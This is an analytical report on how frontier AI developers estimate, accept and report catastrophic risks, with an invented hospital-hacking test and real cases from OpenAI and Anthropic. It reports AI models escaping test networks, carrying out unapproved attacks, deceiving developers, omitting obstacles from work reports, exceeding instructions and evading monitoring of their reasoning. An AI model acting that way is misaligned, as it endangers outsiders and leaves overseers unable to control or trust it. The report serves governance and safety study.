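SaferAI's method has had one trial with human experts, on one kind of crime, with harm measured in money. The models also assume that criminals can get past any safeguards and that defenders don't adapt. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, though they think comparisons between scenarios are useful. They acknowledge that an average represents rare, extreme losses poorly, and that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. That probability is what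 matters for a catastrophic-risk statement, so a developer that borrows the method should calculate it instead of the average.

### Dark speculation

These methods all need an event to rate. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main difficulty with frontier AI is that people have not yet imagined many of the disasters it could cause, and tend to expect ones like those of the past. It proposes that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened, and that a second team, made up of insurance underwriters, estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would then combine the results, and the teams would repeat the process.

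American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. A 2024 questionnaire asked insurers to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium exploded in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. It specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. The questionnaire is a good model for the consequence part of a risk statement but a poor one for the likelihood part, because insurers did not have to estimate the chance of such an attack.

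Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model that divides catastrophes into those that are unimagined, those that are imagined but yet to happen, and those already observed. Each round of storytelling moves some catastrophes from the first group to the second. An analyst who uses only past events gives no weight to either group, so under the model's assumptions, storytelling produces more complete and better calibrated estimates. The model can't show whether a real underwriter would assign a sensible probability to a story about AI.

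The proposal calls for detailed stories about causes and possible remedies. Detail helps underwriters estimate the losses, but it also makes an event feel more likely than it is, as in the flood experiment. Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to work independently, which should help, although the underwriters still have to read the stories. A developer could ask the underwriters to estimate the likelihood from a one-sentence version first, then read the full story to estimate the losses.

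### Risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues define risk thresholds as limits on how much estimated risk is acceptable. In their example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not increase by more than a certain number of percentage points. The company or regulator sets both figures.

They recommend that companies use these limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a year, and a company decides that its model must not add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that costs $1 billion. All the figures in this table are invented.

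| Ability of the model | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of a success within a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 0.001% | 0.02% | None |
| Level A | 0.003% | 0.06% | 0.04 points |
| Level B | 0.02% | 0.4% | 0.38 points |

The capability threshold therefore belongs somewhere between levels A and B. Staff can test new models against it without re-estimating the risk each time. But if the true chance of success at level A is three times the estimate, the increase at that level is already 0.16 points, so the threshold is too high. Errors of that size are quite likely, which is why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds only to inform decisions for now.

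They still see good reasons to set risk limits. A company that considers only capabilities might be strict about cyberattacks and lax about biological weapons without noticing, whereas a limit in deaths or dollars puts both on the same scale. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for managers to look at an estimate and then decide it's acceptable.

A manager who can't move the limit may still push for a lower estimate, and with so much uncertainty there is usually an argument for one. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and having a different person estimate each step of a chain. Dividing the work also prevents one person's optimism from lowering every number in the chain.

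AI companies have no standard limit to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. Some regulators use two limits. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In many industries with two limits, companies must reduce any risk between them as far as is reasonably practicable.

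The limit also has to match the range of scenarios it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast, each set at 30 in a million. The single limit that replaced them is 100 in a million, close to the sum of the three.

Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds, but consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them. That seems right, because the people who might die in a disaster have no say in a limit a company sets for itself.

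### Numbers against words

The obvious objection to all these calculations is that they make guesses look like measurements. Some experts at the workshop doubted that more complex models are worth building when the data are poor, and Jackson and colleagues warn that extra detail may create "a false sense of accuracy". A committee that reads "0.03%" will probably forget that the true figure could be sixteen times higher.

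Murray and colleagues reply that numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which words alone don't. Two assessors can both sign a statement that a break-in is "unlikely" when one means 1 in 20 and the other means 1 in 10,000. If they have to write down a number for each step, they will soon discover the difference and whether it comes from their views of the agent or of the hospital's defences.

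This is a good argument for numbers, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because experts can agree on a number and all be wrong. The number needs to come with a range and a description of the evidence. The range shows how far off the assessors think they could be, and the description helps readers judge whether to trust the range.

Many organisations express likelihood more precisely than words but less precisely than exact numbers. Probability bands are the simplest way to do this, but the British register's lowest band, under 0.2%, would include both a 1-in-1,000 catastrophe and a 1-in-a-billion one. AI developers need more bands at the bottom of the scale, for example one for each power of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers include basic risk matrices (grids of likelihood against impact) in their safety frameworks.

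Scores are less helpful because, although they look precise, a risk owner can't tell from them how likely a hazard is. Stelling and colleagues quote a framework that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability to give each hazard a score from 1 to 64. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, as the maximum suggests, a very rare disaster that is hard to detect (1 × 4 × 4) and a constant minor nuisance that is equally hard to detect (4 × 1 × 4) both score 16.

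How good the evidence for a probability has to be depends on how the estimate will be used. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can give different estimates of the total damage even when the same safeguard reduces it most in both, so a rough estimate may be enough for choosing between safeguards. Checking a risk against a limit may call for a cautious figure, near the top of the range. Some precautions don't need a probability. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, from nuclear power to finance, and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. An AI developer could similarly forbid any test on a network with an open route to the internet, however small the estimated risk.

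### The likelihood in the hacking test

The hospital entry needs one likelihood for the break-in and another for the harm if the break-in happens. Both figures are invented, but multiplying them gives the 20 in a million in the register.

| Question | Best estimate | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will agents gain access to computers that several hospitals share? | 0.2% | 0.05% to 0.8% | Moderate: 40 earlier runs and attacks on 20 copies of hospital systems |
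| If they do, will more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury? | 1% | 0.2% to 5% | Weak: the judgement of four hospital managers, with no comparable case |
| Will both happen? | 20 in a million | 1 to 400 in a million | Weak, because half the calculation is |

The notes beside the entry fix what the numbers refer to:

- **Period:** break-ins during the two-week test, and deaths or permanent injuries within 30 days of the delayed treatment.
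- **Uses:** 100 runs. More runs need a new estimate.
- **Safeguards assumed:** the route to the internet stays open. An engineer stops the agents within ten minutes of an alert during the day, but nobody watches at night.

The combined range is found by multiplying the two low ends together and the two high ends together, which assumes that both estimates are wrong in the same direction. That is cautious but plausible here, because an agent more skilled than staff believe would probably get in more often and do more damage once inside.

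Even a range this wide is useful, because it keeps the developer from relying on the best estimate alone. If the developer's limit for the whole scenario family is 50 in a million, the best estimate for this scenario is well below the limit, but the top of the range is eight times the limit. The table also shows where more work would help. Further test runs could narrow the first range but not the second, which depends on how long the hospitals can treat urgent cases without their shared computers, something the developer could ask them.

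If engineers close the open route, the assessors have to revise the first estimate. If the company also hires someone to watch the traffic at night, the assessors have to revise both estimates, because that person might stop the agents before they get in, or soon enough afterwards to save patients.

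## How developers use risk statements to decide and report

The hospital entry now has a cause, an event, a consequence and a likelihood, but nobody has decided whether the test should go ahead. That decision requires an owner for the entry, a limit to compare the risk with, and someone other than the owner to approve or reject the test. The company, committee, dates and numbers in the following example are invented.

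### The committee says no, then yes

In the layered register, a security engineer was responsible for the hospital scenario. She can test agents on copies of hospital systems, but she can't postpone a test that her manager wants. Her manager, the head of testing, should therefore own the entry, while she keeps her tasks.

The head of testing wants the test to happen, so he shouldn't also be the person who accepts the risk. A safety committee of five people, none of whom works for him, makes that decision. The limit is 50 in a million for the whole family of scenarios in which agents enter outside systems. When the committee meets on 2 June, he points out that the hospital scenario is at 20 in a million, but the family's total is up to 60, so the committee refuses to accept the risk.

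He then goes through the statement and looks for a safeguard for each clause.

| Clause | Safeguard | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 broke into 11 of 20 copies of hospital systems | None | None, since the test exists to measure this skill |
| It left the network unprompted in 2 of 40 runs | Take away passwords the agents don't need | Fewer ways to leave |
| The network has an open route to the internet | Disconnect the software server and load its contents from a disk | No known route |
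| Nobody watches the traffic at night | Put an engineer on the night shift | Faster response |
| Agents may gain access to a hospital's computers | Sound an alarm at any connection to an unapproved machine | Fewer exits that turn into break-ins |
| Urgent treatment would be late and patients would die | Agree with the hospitals on an emergency number and a switch to paper records | Fewer deaths after a break-in |

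The alarm and the night engineer rely on the same network logs. If an agent leaves by a route the logs don't record, both safeguards fail together, so the assessors shouldn't treat them as independent.

After these changes, the assessors lower their estimate of the chance of a break-in from 0.2% to 0.02%, and of the chance of more than 50 victims after a break-in from 1% to 0.5%. Multiplied together, the new estimates give 1 in a million. The other scenarios become less likely too, and the best estimates for the family now add up to 10 in a million: 1 for hospitals, 2 for ambulance dispatch, 1 for water and 6 for unlisted routes. However, the range for unlisted routes goes up to 100 in a million, twice the limit. On 16 June the committee asks outside specialists to try to get out of the rebuilt network. They fail after three days, and on 23 June the committee accepts the risk.

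The finished entry needs a new cause, because the old one mentions a route that no longer exists.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Family | Agents under test gain access to an outside computer system |
| Statement | Version 3 of the agent broke into 11 of 20 copies of hospital systems in May and left the old practice network unprompted in 2 of 40 runs. The rebuilt network has no known route to the internet, but no AI agent has yet tried to leave it. One or more agents may therefore gain access to a hospital's computers without permission during the two-week test, which would delay urgent treatment at every hospital that shares those computers and kill or seriously injure more than 50 patients. |
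| Owner | Head of testing |
| Severity for the public | Above SB 53's limit of 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Likelihood on 2 June | 20 in a million (range 1 to 400) |
| Likelihood on 23 June | 1 in a million (range 0.05 to 20). Evidence: moderate for the break-in, weak for the deaths |
| Main assumption | Real hospital systems are no harder to enter than the copies. Confidence: 60% |
| Safeguards | Disconnected server; fewer passwords; night engineer; alarm; emergency number and paper records |
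| Warning sign and response | Any connection to an unapproved machine. The on-call engineer stops all agents within ten minutes. |
| Decision | Safety committee: refused 2 June, accepted 23 June for version 3 and 100 runs |
| Acceptance ends | After 100 runs, at any warning sign, or when staff install a new version or add tools |
| Related entries | The same break-in with 1 to 50 victims; the company's legal costs |

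Suppose that on the sixth night an agent reaches an outside machine through a printer that nobody knew was online. The engineer stops all the agents after seven minutes, and no hospital is harmed. The earlier notes let the owner restart the agents by himself, which now looks too weak because he is the person who most wants to finish the test. OpenAI's agents got out again in July soon after its staff restarted the tests. In the finished entry, the warning sign ends the acceptance of the risk, so the committee must decide again, using a higher estimate for unlisted routes.

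When version 4 arrives, staff can reuse the entry but not its test results. Until they repeat the tests, the accurate cause to list is that nobody knows how often version 4 leaves a network.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Safety frameworks contain much less than this entry. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked that the companies were treated alike. A firm promise earned a higher score than a phrase such as "we may consider".

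| Area | Median | Best company | Best practice of all twelve combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion.

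Meta scored 41% and xAI 31% on risk modelling, which means tracing how a danger could turn into harm. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal paths, and no company published a probability or severity score for any risk it had modelled. The twelve frameworks therefore contain a few statements with a cause, an event and a consequence, but none with a likelihood. All twelve also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A committee using such a framework could not have refused the hacking test on the grounds that 60 is more than 50.

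The governance results are more surprising, because putting an executive in charge of risk requires no new science, yet the median score for doing so was zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that criterion, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 (a company based in Abu Dhabi) scored 25% for mentioning a related role. On internal audit, seven of the twelve companies scored zero. Governance also has the widest gap between the median and the best combined practice, so it is where companies could improve most by copying one another.

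The assessment has some weaknesses, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They work at SaferAI, and they took their criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author is one of them. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores measure whether a commitment exists, so a company with a badly chosen threshold can still score well. The frameworks have also changed since the assessment. Anthropic, for example, has rewritten the May 2025 policy that the assessment used. Rankings also depend heavily on what the assessors count. This assessment gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. Small differences between companies therefore mean little. The absence of any published likelihood is harder to dismiss, because it applies to all twelve companies.

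### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has since begun to publish something closer to a register. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four main parts: recommendations for the industry, a roadmap of the company's safety goals, Risk Reports, and governance. The part on Risk Reports has separate sections on scope and timing, contents, procedures, publication and redactions, and external review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors.

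In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic aimed to evaluate how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their capabilities and the safeguards already in place. This is a better question than whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the answer has to account for safeguards. The report is about a hundred pages long and concentrates on a few especially prominent risks. Anthropic removed one entire appendix from the public version.

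In one section of that report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development, in any field, was very low. The argument covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report does not adequately support this claim. METR had also seen material that Anthropic did not publish, so the public version's brevity was not the only problem.

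That doesn't mean METR considers the risk high, since a weak argument can have a true conclusion. But a committee that received such a review should treat "very low" as unproven. Without a number, the committee also couldn't tell whether METR and Anthropic disagreed about the evidence or only about what "very low" means.

A company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to the company's log of changes. The Trust is an independent body that helps choose the company's board, and it also receives regular briefings. This arrangement resembles the division of roles in the hacking test, where the head of testing prepares the entry and people who don't work for him decide whether the evidence is good enough.

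### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's decisions about Astra in September 2026 rested on different parts of a risk statement. On 1 September OpenAI designated the model Critical in cybersecurity, which is a finding about capability. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

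Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer through a well-defended browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

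This is strong evidence that Astra can do what the threshold describes to some important systems. The threshold says "many", which is a bigger claim, and OpenAI doesn't say how many would be enough. OpenAI was still right to apply the label, because calling Astra only "High" would have allowed weaker safeguards during development.

The designation supplies only a cause. For the event, OpenAI named two pathways to severe harm: criminals might use the model, or the model might act without permission. It then described safeguards for each, as the head of testing did for his clauses. To guard against criminal use, OpenAI limited access to the most advanced abilities and trained Astra to refuse more often. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test set that used tricks to get round its rules, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. To guard against unauthorised action, OpenAI added monitoring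 and tested whether the model would attack tempting targets placed around a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

From this, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It gave no likelihood, and the test results can't easily substitute for one. If an attacker tried ten tricks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. The real figure could be higher because attackers learn from refusals, or lower because OpenAI has further defences. But a committee would need some estimate of both the likelihood and the damage to compare the risk with a limit.

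The evidence on the second pathway soon looked worse. On 28 September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unapproved attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. The model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that the model often seemed to know it was in a simulation, but also attacked targets it had described as real. A result like this should lead developers to reopen any entry that relies on the zero from OpenAI's own test.

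OpenAI's other decision, to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, became public the same day. This time the reason was how the model tended to behave. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI says the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users.

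Judging by OpenAI's account, giving up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference was a good decision. But the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels measure what a model can do, so they don't explain why GPT-6 Astra was acceptable and GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't. OpenAI must have compared the model with some standard of behaviour, and outsiders don't know what that standard was.

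That became a problem on 17 November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The new model is Critical in cybersecurity too, and is the first OpenAI has released at the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to help develop better AI systems. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), it omits obstacles from reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra does. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model is also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests.

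One of OpenAI's two reasons for holding back GPT-6.1 was how the model described its own work. GPT-6.2 may well be better than GPT-6.1 in this respect, even though it is worse than GPT-6. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard or OpenAI relaxed the standard. A line such as "the model may omit a known obstacle in at most 2% of reports" (an invented figure) would have settled the question.

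### Pauses, and a framework still to come

OpenAI also stopped work several times in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August, it paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

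The next stop came after a model in training used a badly configured part of the network to get limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site. OpenAI has since set up a "Control Room" that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

These pauses show that a developer can stop when it is worried, but not what would make it stop next time, because OpenAI announced each one after the event and set some of the restart conditions during the pause. A company that writes those conditions down beforehand finds it harder to loosen them when a delay becomes expensive. That is why the invented committee's acceptance ends at any warning sign.

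OpenAI is moving towards such rules. In August, it said it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said a framework for these practices was still in progress. In November, OpenAI still rated GPT-6.2 by the old High and Critical levels.

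By then OpenAI had introduced a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. Companies lost points for words like "may" in the assessment of the twelve frameworks. If the advisory group had to sign every acceptance of risk at the Critical level, it would be much clearer who had approved it.

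### What developers have to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of its catastrophic risks. They must also send California summaries of the risks from using models internally, and these summaries could include the hacking test.

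| Rules | Risks from internal use | Incidents | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | An internal-use risk report | Within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
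| EU Code of Practice | Part of the developer's risk reporting, with a full report on each model by the time it goes on the market | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office |

A developer can use the same entries to decide which risks Illinois's SB 315 covers, but should separately check the reporting deadlines and who receives the reports.

The printer incident, in which an agent got out but hurt nobody, might not count as a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. Most of what the law puts in that category involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The company should still record the printer incident, because small incidents like it are its best evidence about the first steps of the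 chain.

If the agents had seriously disrupted a hospital, the EU reporting deadline could have been as short as two days, because the Code sets its shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the entry is already in the register, staff would only have to report which parts of it came true instead of writing a risk statement from scratch.

Internal use needs its own reports because it starts before public release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A quarterly summary could easily arrive after such a model was public. They propose that a company write a new report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, arguing that this use is safe. One format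 would serve California, New York and the EU. The report could usually focus on the most capable or most dangerous model, and signs that an employee might misuse it would mostly go to regulators in confidence.

These reports will matter more if companies stop releasing their strongest models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays Axios interviews in which staff at OpenAI and Anthropic say that some unreleased models may never reach the public. Anthropic responded that keeping a system inside the company doesn't remove the risks, but there would then be no release to prompt a public report.

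Companies also have some room to decide which internal risks they cover. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the California law and the EU Code. The framework applies OpenAI's process to externally deployed models and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get round oversight. The hacking test would fall under this only if leaving the practice network counts as getting round oversight. It probably should, but a developer could avoid the question by covering "any internal use that could harm outsiders".

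### Paperwork

All this may produce a tidy register without changing behaviour, and there is some evidence for that concern from inside the companies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the redesign of Anthropic's policy welcomes the end of old requirements that they felt were distorting the company's safety work. Before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff saw alerts and let the test continue, so a written warning might not have stopped it either.

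The best remedy is to make something practical depend on the entry. In the invented company, the agents' accounts could stay locked until the committee records an acceptance, and lock again when the acceptance ends. A forgotten entry would then delay a test, and somebody would notice. Writing an entry takes few resources compared with other precautions. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

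A company can also count how many proposals its committee has refused or changed. If the count is still zero after two years, the committee is probably a formality, although staff may have learned to submit only safe proposals.

### What the public version leaves out

Developers have good reason to withhold parts of a risk register, since a narrowly specified scenario can teach readers how to carry it out. They can also use that reason to hide material that is merely embarrassing. A reader of Anthropic's first Risk Report can't tell which motive explains the missing appendix.

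SB 53 partly addresses this. A company may remove trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. For the hacking test, the company could publish the event, the consequence, a likelihood band and the committee's decision, give the regulator the full entry, and let an outside reviewer also see the test results.

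METR's review is the best evidence that such an arrangement can work, because METR had access to private material, reached an unwelcome conclusion and published it. But the review depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A company that wanted to avoid criticism could have shared less or chosen another reviewer. The Trust's new powers are therefore worth having, and a regulator with the right to demand the full entry would be even better.

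The timing of a report matters as well as its content. A hospital that needs to change its passwords, for example, gets little use from a complete report that arrives a month late. Jackson reports that OpenAI seemingly waited weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

### Moving the limit

A company can rewrite a limit it can't meet. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, explaining in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would handle the danger through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that downgrading deception was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Another researcher thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. Both have a point, because the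 risk was hard to measure and moving it to another document didn't reduce it.

xAI's case is harder to defend. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version omitted. By the time the final version was released, xAI's Grok 4 model had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy caused the sharpest argument. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses the company of breaking promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, but replies that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. These caveats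 are a fair defence against the charge of deception, but they also mean that outsiders should never have relied heavily on the promise.

Developers need some freedom to revise their limits, because a limit set in 2023 may be wrong for a 2026 model. Jackson argues that governments should decide which models are safe enough to release, since companies have strong financial reasons to be lenient with themselves. OpenAI's leaders have instead proposed shared capability limits, which a company could pass only after proving that its safeguards are adequate. According to InfoCom, the limits could move as safety techniques improve, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce them. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published for its preferred measure, because those values come from the company's own code.

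Until someone outside the company sets its limits, the company can at least list the past decisions that each change to a limit would have reversed. SB 53 already requires it to publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days, and it could publish the list with them. If the invented company raised its limit from 50 to 100 in a million, the list would include the decision of 2 June, because under the new limit the committee would have approved the hacking test with the route to the internet still open.
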